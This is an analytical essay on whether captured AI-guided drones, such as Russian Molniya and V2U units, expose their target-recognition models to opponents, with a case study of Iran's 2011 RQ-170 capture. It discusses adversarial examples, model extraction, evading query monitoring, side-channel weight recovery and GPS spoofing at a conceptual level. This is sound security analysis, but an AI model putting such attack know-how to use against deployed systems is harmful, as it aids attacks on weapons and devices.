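# Captured drones and weapons as a source of white-box access to military AI

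## What an opponent can learn from a captured AI weapon

Some drones and missiles carry a small computer that runs a trained AI model. This is usually a target-recognition model, a neural network that finds and labels objects in camera images so that the weapon can steer toward them. Some of these weapons come down without exploding, and an opponent who recovers one has the hardware that ran the model. A captor who also gains complete knowledge of the model can search in private for inputs that fool it. One common argument holds that capture makes such knowledge normal in war, while people who attack civilian AI systems mostly have to work without access to the model's internals. This argument depends on what a captor can actually learn from the weapon.

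Ukrainian specialists had several such weapons to examine in the summer of 2026. Russia had been testing AI-guided versions of the Molniya, a strike drone, against the city of Zaporizhzhia since May, and an attack in July killed three people. Some of the drones failed to detonate and stayed largely intact, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of reporting by The New York Times. They carried a camera and a minicomputer but no antenna for contact with an operator. The computer had no encryption, so the specialists could view its stored terrain images and read the code, which showed what kinds of target the system could recognize.

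That is a good deal of information, but it does not include the model itself. Propane tanks were reportedly one of the target categories (The Insider, *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, 2026). A captor who knows this still does not know how a tank must look, from what angle and in what light, before the network detects one. That depends on the weights, the numbers that the model learned in training, and neither account mentions them.

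### The parts of an AI-guided drone

The V2U, a Russian loitering munition (a drone that searches or waits over an area, then destroys itself in striking a target), is a well-documented example. It has a wingspan of about 1.2 meters and carries up to 3.5 kilograms, according to Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026). Its onboard computer, a civilian Nvidia Jetson module, runs the software that interprets images from a camera. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), describing what appears to be the same drone, also lists a laser rangefinder and a fast drive of more than 100 gigabytes. The V2U also has a downward-facing LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, which may help it follow the terrain, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details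 Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025).

For a captor interested in the AI, the drive matters most. Besides the operating system and the guidance program, a drive like this can hold terrain images for navigation and a model file. The V2U has a single satellite-positioning module, and Ukrainian defense intelligence assumes that the drone finds its way by comparing live camera images with preloaded photographs of the ground, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (2025). The model file contains the weights, usually together with the architecture, which is the arrangement of layers and connections. The model file is the more valuable find because it is probably identical in every drone that left the workshop with the same software version, while the terrain images are specific to one mission or one stretch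 of front.

A radio link is optional, and accounts conflict on whether the V2U has one. Ukrainian intelligence described a modem that lets an operator fly the drone over the mobile phone network. In *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Bondar (2026) reports that intercepted V2Us lacked the components an operator would need. Differences between production batches could explain the conflict.

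### Captured drones that contain no model

Many captured drones contain no model weights. An ordinary first-person-view drone sends video over a radio or fiber-optic link to a pilot, who does all the target recognition. A preprogrammed drone flies to coordinates using autopilot software that engineers wrote as explicit rules. A captor can still learn from that code. The Shahed-136, an Iranian design that Russia fires at Ukraine in large numbers, was long a preprogrammed drone. When Ukraine shot down a variant with an infrared camera and an AI computer in June 2025, Mezha's *GUR revealed the filling of the new Iranian Shahed with AI* described target recognition as a new ability for the type.

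That same month, the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither side had yet used AI drones at scale, and that both had focused on fiber-optic drones while machine vision matured. Meduza reports that by August 2026 machine vision was widely used for the last stretch of an attack, after an operator had picked the target. Drones that pick their own targets were still experimental on both sides.

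A drone can carry a computer designed for AI without having a learned model on it. In the simpler form of machine vision, the drone stores an image of the target and stays locked on to it. Some trackers do this by comparing a patch of pixels from one frame to the next, with no trained network. Ukrinform's *New deadly Shaheds now fitted with camera, AI* reports that the computer in the new Shahed compares the camera picture with "downloaded models", which could mean neural networks or stored reference pictures. A drone that picks out an object by category when nobody has pointed to it, as the Molniya apparently did, is better evidence of a learned model.

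### Why the model travels with the weapon

Building a model and using it are separate jobs. In training, developers collect a large number N of images, attach the right answer to each (a box around a truck, say, with the label "truck"), and let an algorithm adjust the weights until the model's answers come close to the right ones. Write x for an image, y for its right answer, w for the weights and f(x; w) for the model's answer. The algorithm then looks for the w that makes the average loss as small as possible:

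(1/N) Σ L(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

Here L measures how wrong a single answer is. Running the model takes far less than training it. The weights stay fixed, and the model computes f(x; w) for each new image x. A drone in flight therefore needs the architecture f and the weights w, but not the N training images or the machines that did the training.

A weapon that recognizes targets under jamming must carry its model's weights aboard. A phone app can leave the model f and its weights w on a company's server and send pictures over the network, but a drone near the front cannot count on a network, because jamming cuts its link to the operator. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Ukrainian developers turned to machine vision largely because it lets a drone hold its course to the target after the signal is gone. Encryption can hide the weights in storage, but the chip still has to compute with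 them whenever the model runs.

### White-box, gray-box and black-box access

Security researchers sort attackers by how much they know about a model. *ATLAS* (2020), a catalog of attacks on AI systems that the US nonprofit MITRE still updates, has an entry called Full AI Model Access, which it equates with "white-box" access and defines as "complete knowledge of the model architecture, its parameters, and class ontology". Parameters are the weights, and the class ontology is the list of categories the model can output. The published accounts from Zaporizhzhia establish the class ontology but leave the architecture and parameters open.

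The entry also explains that an attacker with an offline copy can prepare an adversarial example, an input altered to make the model misread it, and check that it works where the owner is unlikely to notice. Elsewhere in the catalog, MITRE adds that an attacker may verify an attack once and then use it against many devices running copies of the same model. Weapons fit that description well. The Institute for the Study of War wrote that Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 of its swarm drones a day in the spring of 2025. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that Ukrainian firms build AI guidance software as a standalone product for many kinds of drone. One captured drone could therefore expose the model used in several others.

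In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines a white-box attacker as one who knows the training data as well as the model. A captor who has the model and its weights but not the data would therefore have gray-box access according to NIST, but white-box access according to MITRE.

MITRE's definition is more useful for captured weapons. To find the changes in an image that most affect a model's answer, an attacker has to calculate how f(x; w) responds to each pixel, and the architecture f and weights w are enough to do this. So white-box access here means full knowledge of a model, including its architecture and weights, with freedom to run it offline. The training data matter later, when the owner retrains the model and the captor wants to guess what has changed.

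Gray-box access means knowing part of a model, such as its architecture or the public model its developers started from, but not its final weights. This is useful because organizations often train an open architecture on their own data, and MITRE points out that an attacker who knows the architecture can build a more realistic stand-in for the model. Bondar finds that Russian developers do much the same, adapting Western and Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Bondar's examples are mostly language models, however, so the finding only suggests that the vision models in drones are built this way.

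Black-box access is the ability to give a model inputs and see its outputs, without seeing inside it. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical kind because they use interfaces that exist for normal use. It says white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, and that researchers study them mainly to test systems against the worst case. If opponents regularly obtain model weights from captured weapons, military developers face that worst case routinely.

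A still weaker form of access, which MITRE lists as access to the physical environment, requires no capture. Anyone who can change what the camera sees has it, including soldiers under the drone, though they can learn the model's output only by watching where the drone goes.

### Five levels of possession

What a captor holds can range from burnt circuit boards to the opponent's whole training operation. Five levels cover the range.

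1. Wreckage that shows only components. The captor can identify the chips and sensors, and often who made them and when. Markings on the Jetson module from a Russian S-71M cruise missile, for instance, dated it to March 2025, as The Insider reported. Such finds add up: Bondar's study covers 705 AI-related components from Russian unmanned systems and attributes about 57 percent of the processors to US firms. About the model itself the parts reveal little beyond a ceiling on its size, which memory and processing speed impose.

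2. Readable storage. The captor can open files. Terrain images indicate where the drone was meant to fly, and the guidance code can reveal the target categories and perhaps the name of a public model on which the developers built. That amounts to gray-box access at best, unless the model file is among the readable files. The Zaporizhzhia specialists reached at least this level, and since their module had no encryption, the weights were probably within reach as well.

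3. A working unit that accepts images without limit. The captor shows the model one picture after another and records what it reports. This is black-box access, in an unusually comfortable form. MITRE notes that the owner of an online service may be monitoring the queries an attacker sends, whereas nobody monitors a drone in the captor's workshop. The captor can also use the recorded answers as labels to train a second model that imitates the first, a technique that MITRE's *Extract AI Model* describes. The imitation may behave much like the original, but its weights are different.

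4. The weights. Together with the architecture they give white-box access. The captor can copy the model, run it on any suitable computer and calculate its response to any image. The drone is no longer necessary.

5. The training data and the retraining system. These show what the model has and has not seen, and how the developers are likely to correct it. A captured drone normally contains neither. The company Enabled Intelligence planned to train drone models on 500,000 hours of footage from Ukraine, according to Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*. Even at a modest one gigabyte an hour, that would fill about 5,000 drives of 100 gigabytes. Systems that gather and sort such footage run in the cloud; Ukraine's Delta is one, and the Institute for the Study of War argued in 2025 that Russia still had to build an equivalent.

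The levels rank what a captor has, but a captor does not have to reach them in order. A drone may start up normally and label every picture it is shown while its weights stay encrypted. The captor can then query the model indefinitely but cannot read its weights unless another method works, such as a side-channel attack, which recovers secrets from a chip's physical emissions. In principle, a crash could also destroy the processor but spare an unencrypted drive, leaving the captor with the weights without ever having had a working unit. Replacing the processor would not be hard if it were a civilian product such as Nvidia's Jetson, which costs a few hundred dollars and which Nvidia concedes is widely available from resellers.

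Recovering the training data from the weights is the hardest step for an opponent that has only a captured drone. NIST describes attacks that infer facts about the data from a finished model, such as whether a particular image was in the training set. These attacks recover only fragments, far less than the footage, labels and software that the developers use to produce the next version. An opponent would have to steal those from the developers, which it could try without capturing a drone.

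## Three views of how much capture matters

Few people dispute that a captor who has a model's weights can study the model freely. People disagree about how often captors get the weights, how much this helps them, and whether war is special in this respect. One view is that capture gives military opponents a kind of access that attackers of civilian AI seldom have. A second is that captors usually end up with little they can use. A third is that the access is real, but that anyone can get the same access by buying a phone or a car.

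### Capture sets military AI apart

Comiter made the fullest case for this view in *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a report for Harvard's Belfer Center (2019). Comiter expected the loss and capture of AI equipment to "be routine in future conflicts". The argument has five steps:

1. A weapon that must work under jamming carries its model with it.
2. Its owner sends it to the enemy on purpose, and in large numbers, so some copies will arrive in a condition to be studied.
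3. The enemy is a state, with laboratories, specialists and time.
4. Once the enemy has copied the model, the owner can neither take the copy back nor see what the enemy does with it.
5. The enemy can therefore work out in private what fools the model, then use the result against every weapon that runs it.

Most of this argument is in Comiter's report. The step about laboratories is a reconstruction, but it is easy to accept for any country that fields its own AI weapons.

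Comiter attributes the first step to limited bandwidth as well as jamming. Battlefields were unlikely to have enough bandwidth for cloud computing, so the US Defense Department made it a priority to run AI on equipment in the field.

Large strike and production figures support the second step. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an article from the US Army War College, reports that open-source trackers had documented roughly 2,800 strikes by the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition, by mid-2024. Militarnyi's *Russians Begin Complaining About German HX-2 Drone Strikes* reports that the German company Helsing planned to make 6,000 HX-2 strike drones for Ukraine, and that a photograph from February 2026 shows Russian forces with the remains of one. These figures show how much hardware reaches the enemy, but they are weaker evidence that anyone recovers a model, since a munition that strikes its target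 has normally blown itself up.

Comiter also explains why an owner might not notice that a model is compromised. An enemy who has found a way to fool the model can wait for a critical moment to use it, and the weapons will perform as usual until then. Loitering munitions make this problem worse because they are not meant to return, so a missing one does not alert its owner to a possible capture.

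Military training data are expensive to collect and label, so Comiter expected the armed services to share datasets, models and tools, which would spread the damage from a single theft. Comiter concluded that armed forces should protect AI systems as carefully as they protect aircraft and weapons that an enemy might capture.

Military AI looks exceptional here because of an implicit comparison with AI that companies run as an online service. Those companies keep the weights to themselves and can close suspicious accounts. RAND, a US research organization, calls the weights an AI company's "crown jewels" in a report on preventing their theft. GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* suggests that leading AI companies may refuse to let their models run locally in combat zones because of the risk of theft. If so, these companies already take capture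 seriously.

The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because monitoring an online service has limits. Several defenses look for odd patterns in a single user's queries. According to *AI Model Extraction Attacks* (2026), which discusses military networks in particular, an attacker can evade these defenses by spreading the queries over many coordinated users. The attacker gets only an imitation of the model, not its weights, but doesn't need to capture any hardware.

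Starck, Bierbrauer and Maxwell (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Real Risks*, apply the same idea to a captured drone. They point out that a captor can imitate a model in this way even if the owner has encrypted it. This makes encryption look less useful, but imitating a model does not give white-box access to it. Their own example doesn't require capture, since an enemy sends out different types of vehicles and notes which ones the AI reacts to, at the risk of losing the vehicles.

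### Capture yields little

A captured weapon helps an attacker only if the model survives, the captor can read it, it is worth having, the enemy is still using it, and fooling it is a better plan than stopping the weapon some other way. People who think capture yields little expect at least one of these conditions to fail in most cases. The full argument is a reconstruction from several sources, each of which defends part of it.

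The simplest condition is that the weapon's storage survives. A loitering munition that works as intended explodes, and one that fails may still burn or hit the ground hard enough to ruin its storage.

*Protecting Drones In the Event of Compromise or Capture* (2026), from the US defense electronics company Mercury Systems, addresses whether a captor can read what survives. It tells designers to assume that the enemy will get the drone. The drone should encrypt its stored data and erase them quickly when it loses contact or detects tampering. A captor would then find "nothing of value", even with full physical possession and complete control of the operating system. This is a sales document, and the claim describes the design's goal, not a test result. Erasing data on lost contact also would not suit a drone that carries an AI model so that it can keep flying after jamming cuts its link. That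 drone would have to rely on detecting tampering.

US officials made a simpler argument in September 2026, after Iran recovered a Dive-LD, an underwater drone built by Anduril, near the Strait of Hormuz. US Central Command said that the drone carried no sensitive data or classified equipment (Free Press Journal, *What Is Dive-LD?*, 2026). The Pentagon added that the drone had malfunctioned more than a day earlier (Ali and Brock, *Iran says it captured US submarine drone in Strait of Hormuz*, 2026). The Iranian state outlet PressTV, however, claimed in *Prize catch beneath the waves* (2026) that the capture could expose advanced technology, navigation data and intelligence about the seabed.

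Both governments had an interest in their version. Outside assessments were closer to the American one. Trevithick (2026), in *Everything We Know About The U.S. Navy's Submersible Drone Iran Just Captured*, called the loss significant but noted that the Navy had a system designed to be risked in contested waters. Tom's Hardware's *Iran could potentially reverse-engineer captured US underwater drone* reported that analysts thought Iran was unlikely to gain a decisive advantage. The public argument was about equipment and data in general, so it does not settle whether Iran obtained an AI model. It also shows that keeping secrets off any vehicle the enemy might capture can limit the damage.

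Hardware limits have the same effect for the most capable AI. GovAI estimates that it will take at least one to three years before systems as capable as today's best fit aboard most drones. Until then, it expects armed forces to run their most sophisticated models on computers elsewhere or on a few large, expensive platforms. White's *From War Booty to War Learning* (Lieber Institute, 2026) similarly warns that a captured platform may hold "only a fraction" of the capability that matters. This is reassuring about large general-purpose models but much less so about target recognition, because the small model aboard the drone is the one an enemy needs to hide a truck from it.

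The main support for the last two conditions, that the model is still in use and that fooling it is the best plan, comes from *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues. The study estimates that a software update can reach the field within hours once the owner has detected an attack and developed a fix. It also finds that ordinary countermeasures are often cheaper and more effective than attacks on the network. Smoke, for instance, hides a vehicle from a camera whatever the model's weights are, and gunfire can bring down a drone without any knowledge of its software. Jamming still works on drones that need a pilot, but it is a poor example here because developers put models aboard largely so that drones could keep attacking when jammed.

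Large numbers weaken some of these obstacles more than others. Suppose that each lost drone has a chance p of coming down with its storage intact, and that the enemy recovers n drones running the same model. The chance that at least one is intact is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is only 1 percent and n is 300, this is about 95 percent. At the rate reported for Russia's swarm drones in spring 2025, six to ten days of launches would supply 300, if the other side found them all. The 1 percent is only an illustration, but it shows that a side using these weapons in bulk cannot count on crashes and explosions to keep a model secret.

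Encryption doesn't fit the formula's assumption that each drone is a separate chance. A laboratory that cannot break the encryption on one drone will probably fail on 299 more with the same design, although the extra drones give it more to practice on. If it finds a general method, it can probably read them all. Replacing the model frequently helps by reducing n, the number of drones the enemy can collect before the version changes.

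### The access is real but not peculiar to war

This view is a reconstruction. Researchers have published the premises, mostly in work on the security of commercial products, but no named author appears to have put them together as an argument about captured weapons. At its strongest it runs as follows:

1. Phones, cars and cameras also carry models, because local processing is fast and works without a connection.
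2. Anyone can buy such a device and take as long as they like over it.
3. Anyone can download an open-weight model, with no device to break into.
4. Some weapons run models that their developers adapted from public ones.
5. Full knowledge of a model is therefore available to civilian attackers too, and an enemy may know a good deal about a weapon's model before capturing one.

The best support comes from *BarraCUDA* (2023), in which Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues used a side-channel attack to recover model weights from two Nvidia Jetson boards, which belong to the same product family as the computer in the Russian V2U. They note that many commercial products, including cameras, autonomous vehicles and drones, have to withstand an attacker with "unfettered physical control". *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (2026) studies the danger that a model exposed on one device poses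 to other devices.

An attacker who buys a phone has some advantages over one who captures a drone. The phone arrives undamaged, and if the first attempt ruins it, the attacker can buy another of the same model. A captor has to work with the drones that come down, whatever their condition.

Millions of civilians have the hardware, but far fewer have the equipment and skill to extract a protected model from it. Horvath and colleagues conclude that attacks on models of moderate size are well within the capabilities of "well-resourced adversaries", a description that fits a military laboratory better than most phone owners. The argument that a state is a special kind of attacker therefore still has some force. This advantage matters less where the manufacturer left the model unprotected, and not at all for open-weight models, which need no extraction.

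The claim that weapons run public models is plausible but has limits. The Russian examples from Bondar are mostly language models. GovAI also sees pressure to adopt public models in the United States. The leading American companies keep their weights private and restrict military uses, so drone developers cannot fine-tune these models (train them further) on military data. Open-weight models avoid much of this difficulty, and GovAI judges that the best of them are Chinese. If an American drone were built on a Chinese model, China and everyone else would already have its architecture and starting weights. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so an enemy who knows only the public starting point has gray-box access.

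### Two different comparisons

The claims "capture sets military AI apart" and "the access is not peculiar to war" can both be true, because the first compares weapons with closed online services and the second compares them with consumer devices.

| Type of AI | Where the weights are | How an outsider gets them | What the owner can do after a theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed online service | On the company's servers | Breaks in, or recruits an insider | Replace the model and watch for attacks on the service |
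| Consumer device | On every device sold | Buys one and extracts the model | Update the devices, if they still receive updates |
| AI-guided weapon | On every weapon launched | Recovers one and extracts the model | Change the model in later weapons |
| Open-weight model | On public websites | Downloads them | Publish a new version |

A weapon is much more like a phone than like a chatbot on a company's servers. Weapons and phones both leave their owner's control with the weights inside, and the owner cannot retrieve a copy that somebody has made. They differ mainly in who extracts the weights and why. A buyer may want to copy a competitor's product, while a captor may want to keep a drone from recognizing a tank.

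Military systems also belong in different rows. If a model sorts surveillance footage in a data center, losing a camera drone that feeds it would not expose the weights. Such a system is much like a closed online service, where the main worry is theft by hackers or spies. Capture may well also yield little from a well-protected missile and a great deal from a cheap drone with no encryption, like the ones that fell at Zaporizhzhia.

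### The questions that divide the three views

Some of the disagreement disappears once the comparison is clear. What remains depends on five questions, most of them about facts.

1. **Do captors recover a readable model in practice?** It is easy to find reports of recovered chips, files and target lists. A confirmed case in which a captor copied the weights and ran the model would be much stronger evidence that capture sets military AI apart. If recoveries nearly always stop at components, most of that argument is about what could happen.

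2. **Does protection hold?** Mercury promises that a captor will find nothing of value, and Horvath and colleagues extracted weights from commercial hardware. Neither is a direct test of the case that matters, which is a state laboratory with several identical drones and whatever protection the manufacturer could afford to put in them.

3. **Does full knowledge add much to an attack?** An attacker without the weights can build an adversarial example on a substitute model and use it against the real one, which is a transfer attack. If these work nearly as well, capture adds little. That would be poor comfort for the weapon's owner, since keeping the weights secret would not protect it much either.

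4. **How long does the knowledge last?** Sending out a new model may take hours, but the owner first has to suspect that something is wrong, and Comiter's patient enemy would try to prevent that. It also matters whether an attack designed for the old model still works on its replacement. If it usually does, frequent updates are less of a defense than they appear.

5. **How common is the same access among civilians?** This depends partly on whom one counts. Somebody who attacks a chatbot through its website normally never sees the weights, while somebody who attacks an open-weight model has them from the start. Between the two are the owners of phones and cars, who possess the hardware but may or may not be able to get the model out.

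## What Iran gained from the RQ-170 captured in 2011

In early December 2011 an RQ-170 Sentinel, an American stealth reconnaissance drone, came down largely intact in northeastern Iran. It is the best-known capture of an advanced drone, and enough time has passed for some of its effects to show. Iran has since claimed to have decoded the drone's data and copied its airframe, and an Iranian engineer said Iran used what it had learned from earlier captures to take this one. Outside evidence supports some of these claims much more strongly than others.

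### The loss of the drone and the options for destroying it

Lockheed Martin built the unarmed RQ-170 for the US Air Force. *Lockheed Martin RQ-170 Sentinel* (Parsch, 2024) describes it as a tailless flying wing with a span of about 12 meters and a belly bay for cameras, radar and other intelligence equipment. It flew from Kandahar, Afghanistan, over countries where other US drones would have shown up on radar, and it helped watch the compound in Pakistan where US forces killed Osama bin Laden, as Air & Space Magazine's *The Drone that Stalked Bin Laden* recounts. Reporters have surmised that the flights over Iran were meant to gather information about its nuclear program.

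NATO first suggested that the drone might be one its operators had lost over western Afghanistan. US officials later acknowledged a joint CIA-military reconnaissance mission, according to Fox News' *Iran Releases Video of Reported Downed Drone*.

US officials at first thought that Iran had not noticed the crash. They considered sending commandos or local agents to recover the wreck, sending a team to blow it up, or bombing it. A US official told Fox News that they rejected all three options because Iran might discover the operation and call it an act of war.

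The objection was political and doesn't apply everywhere. Bellingcat's *Has Iran Been Hacking U.S. Drones?* (2019) shows from video and satellite images that a US Gray Eagle drone made a forced landing in Iraq in July 2016 and was then destroyed by an airstrike, almost certainly to keep it out of enemy hands. Two countries already at war would not have to worry that such a strike might start a war, but few owners would risk an aircraft to bomb every cheap drone that fails to explode.

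Iran showed the RQ-170 on state television with a dent in its left wing and anti-American banners hiding its underside. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Return to Sender* reported that President Obama then said, "We have asked for it back." Iran refused. According to the U.S. Air Force, Defense Secretary Leon Panetta had not expected Iran to agree, and said it was difficult to know how much engineering knowledge Iran could get from the parts.

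### How the drone came down

Iran first said that it had shot the drone down. Iranian officers also claimed to have taken control through the drone's satellite link, which Parsch considers most likely false. The most detailed explanation came from an engineer working on the drone in Iran, who spoke anonymously for The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, published in December 2011. The engineer said that Iranian specialists had jammed the drone's communications, which forced it onto autopilot, and had then sent it false GPS signals so that it landed in Iran as if it had reached its base in Afghanistan. According to the engineer, this did not require breaking into the control link, so the account contradicts both of the others.

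US officials said that the drone had developed mechanical trouble and that its remote pilots had lost control of it. They could not explain how it then reached the ground nearly whole.

The engineer said the hidden underside had been damaged in a hard landing, because the altitudes of the landing site and the home base differed by a few meters. This fits the spoofing account, but a drone that glided down after a malfunction could have damaged its underside in the same way.

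GPS spoofing means sending a receiver counterfeit satellite signals so that it calculates a false position. Six months after the RQ-170 was lost, a University of Texas team showed that spoofing could work on a drone. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes the test, which the team ran at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico at the invitation of the Department of Homeland Security. Their transmitter stood about 620 meters from a small civilian helicopter drone hovering on autopilot. The false signals moved the drone off its position and, in the last three trials, forced it downward. The University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* calls this the first unequivocal demonstration that spoofing can commandeer a drone.

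The test was much easier than the feat Iran described. The researchers owned the drone, had a safety pilot standing by, and controlled it only briefly. They found that crashing a drone is not difficult but steering it precisely is, partly because the attacker must know its true position to within meters. A later study, *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs*, also treats complete control without a crash as a separate, hard problem.

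The civilian drone also relied on open GPS signals, while a CIA drone should have used the encrypted military ones, which are far harder to fake. Shepard and colleagues therefore call the Iranian account "highly questionable". They note other experts' suggestion that the RQ-170 might have switched to civilian GPS when jamming blocked the military signals. No public source shows that its designers programmed it to do so. The RQ-170 probably also had inertial navigation, which tracks a craft's motion with onboard sensors that radio signals cannot affect.

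Some specialists took the engineer more seriously. Robert Densmore, a former US Navy electronic warfare specialist, told The Christian Science Monitor that diverting a drone in this way was "certainly possible", though not easy. In March 2026 the International Institute for Strategic Studies wrote in *Uninhabited Middle East* that the circumstances of the crash landing had still not been fully explained.

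Whether Iran landed the RQ-170 by spoofing or recovered it after a malfunction affects how often an enemy can expect to get an undamaged drone. A country that could land drones by spoofing could choose which types to collect instead of waiting for one to malfunction. Iran still claims to have this ability. In November 2026, Press TV's *IRGC Navy captures US MQM-170 drone intact in electronic warfare operation* (2026) announced another such capture, of a type that Trevithick (2026), in *Let's Talk About The U.S. Target Drone Iran Claims To Have Recovered*, describes as a target drone.

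### The claim that Iran decoded the data

Within days of the display, an Iranian member of parliament said the country was in the "final stages" of unlocking the drone's software, according to AFP's *We will reverse-engineer US drone* (2011). A year later, General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, commander of the Revolutionary Guard's aerospace force, said Iran had decoded all the drone's data without foreign help and knew "step by step" where it had traveled, the Associated Press (2012) reported.

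As proof that Iran had decoded the drone's data, Hajizadeh described its missions and said that none over Iran were nuclear-related. This contradicted the US press, which had widely reported that the drone was watching Iran's nuclear program. The emptywheel blog post *Iran Claims to Have Decoded All Data From Captured ScanEagle and RQ-170* suggested that the drone might have been searching for sites that Iran had never declared. In that case, Iran could have read the flight records correctly and still denied that the sites were nuclear. Hajizadeh also had a political reason for the denial, since it supported Iran's argument that Washington was using the nuclear issue as an excuse for hostile acts. Iran could also have made the same statement without decoding any data.

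Iran offered the same kind of proof for a ScanEagle, a smaller American drone that it said it had captured in December 2012. It claimed to have extracted all the data within a day, and said the drone had been watching Iranian oil terminals. The claim about the terminals was plausible, but anyone who knew how the US used ScanEagles in the Gulf could have guessed it.

Better evidence comes from video that Iran released in February 2013. Iran said the RQ-170's camera had recorded it while the drone was operating from Kandahar, before the crash. The Aviationist (2026) accepts that Iran retrieved the footage from the drone. If so, Iran could read at least some of the stored files.

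Footage from the RQ-170 would not show that Iran had broken any encryption. The drone may have stored its video unencrypted, or the footage may have come from an intercepted transmission. In 2008 the US military discovered that insurgents in Iraq, probably with Iranian help, were watching live video from its drones because the signal was unencrypted. Bellingcat reports that encrypting the whole Predator and Reaper fleet probably took until 2014. General Hajizadeh's later record is another reason for caution. In 2019 he claimed that Iran had taken control of seven or eight US drones over Syria and Iraq. Bellingcat found that the accompanying video was probably genuine but did not support his claim.

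Iran therefore probably recovered some data from the RQ-170, but the only evidence that it decoded everything is statements by its own officials.

### The claim that Iran copied the airframe

The evidence that Iran copied the aircraft is much stronger, because others have seen the copies fly. Iran displayed a full-size copy beside the original in May 2014 and claimed a first flight that November, according to AIN's *Iran Claims First Flight of Reverse Engineered RQ-170 Drone*. Iran called this type the Simorgh, and a smaller, armed type, the Saeqeh, followed in 2016.

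It was unclear how much of the RQ-170 Iran had copied. In 2016, the Washington Institute's *Iran Shows Off Its Bounty of Crashed Drones and New UAVs* judged that Iran might be close to matching the RQ-170's aerodynamics but could still be years away from reproducing its internal systems and electronics. The new model carried four missiles under its body, which would have ruined its stealth. Janes, the defense publisher, noted that the model had no apparent targeting system.

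On February 10, 2018, an Israeli helicopter shot down an Iranian flying-wing drone that had taken off from Syria. Brigadier General Tomer Bar of the Israeli Air Force identified it as a Simorgh and said that Iran had "more or less duplicated" the American drone, according to Defense News (2018). Tal Inbar, an Israeli drone specialist, was less sure of the type because the video showed no trail of hot air from a jet engine. Other experts thought its shape strongly resembled that of a Saeqeh, according to a Washington Post report reproduced by the University of Plymouth (2018). Two months later, the Israeli military concluded that the drone had been carrying explosives to attack a target in Israel, according to a second Defense News report (2018).

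The incident showed that Iran could send a drone of this shape on a real mission, and that the copy's stealth was poor, at least against Israel, which said it had tracked the drone from takeoff. The Israeli statements did not establish whether any of the electronics came from the RQ-170.

TWZ's *Iran’s RQ-170 Clone Crashes Suspiciously On 10th Anniversary Of The Real One* (2021) called Iran's smaller copies of the RQ-170 crude and found that none came close to the original's capabilities. It still considered them a major threat because of their long range and somewhat reduced radar signature, and credited Iran with getting large tailless aircraft, which are notoriously unstable, to fly. IISS describes the smaller types only as "inspired by" the RQ-170 and reports that poor access to good sensors still limits Iranian drones. A US military video from April 2026 appears to show an airstrike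 on one of the copies, though The Aviationist warns that it may have been a decoy.

### The claim that earlier captures taught Iran how to take this one

The engineer told The Christian Science Monitor that Iran had developed its technique by studying simpler American drones it had shot down or captured in earlier years. This claim is the closest parallel to the argument about AI, because a captor with a model's weights would also study one weapon to defeat the next.

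Iran certainly had other foreign drones to study, though it is less clear when it got them. In 2016 it exhibited a nearly complete Predator, a ScanEagle and two other American types. The Washington Institute could not determine where every drone came from, and noted that allies or local groups might have supplied some. It also found that Iran had labeled the Predator as a different model and mistaken what was probably an Armenian drone for an Israeli one. If these were honest mistakes, Iran may not have studied the drones very thoroughly.

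There is good evidence that Iran learned to build drones from captured ones. According to IISS, an Iranian manufacturer reverse-engineered an Israeli Hermes that crash-landed in Iran in the late 2000s and enlarged the design to make the Shahed 129, the country's first large, long-endurance drone. Iran also copied the ScanEagle, and observers have seen one version of the copy in Syria since 2013.

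Learning from a captured drone how to bring down a different type is a separate skill. The only evidence that Iran used earlier captures to bring down the RQ-170 is one anonymous engineer's account, which depends on the disputed claim that Iran spoofed the drone's GPS signal. If the RQ-170 came down because of a malfunction, lessons from the earlier drones played no part.

### Was the gain mostly propaganda?

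Shortly after Iran displayed the RQ-170, the defense analyst Peter W. Singer argued in Brookings' *What Does the Downed U.S. Drone in Iran Mean for U.S. Security?* that Iran had gained little beyond a propaganda victory. He wrote that the loss did not change the military balance and that Iran lacked the skills and factories to copy the drone "in a major way". He thought the drone was most valuable to Iran as something to trade with other countries, noting that Serbia had sold parts of a crashed US stealth fighter in the 1990s. A US official, however, told Fox News that the loss was huge and made the stealth helicopter tail left behind in the bin Laden raid "look like a pittance".

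The later copies mostly support Singer. Iran demonstrably reproduced the tailless shape, which Singer considered the least secret part because engineers everywhere knew the essentials. Singer called the sensors the "jewel", and there is no public sign that Iran has matched them. But even an inferior copy can be useful for more than propaganda. Iran sent one carrying explosives toward Israel a little over six years after the capture.

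The prediction about trade is harder to check. Hajizadeh denied that Russia or China had helped with the decoding, but Iran did share other drones with Russia. It showed Russian experts several American drones in July 2011, before it had the RQ-170, and in 2013 it presented its copy of the ScanEagle to the commander of Russia's aerospace forces. This makes a similar exchange over the RQ-170 easy to imagine, but it doesn't show that Russia or China examined the drone.

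### What the case can show about AI

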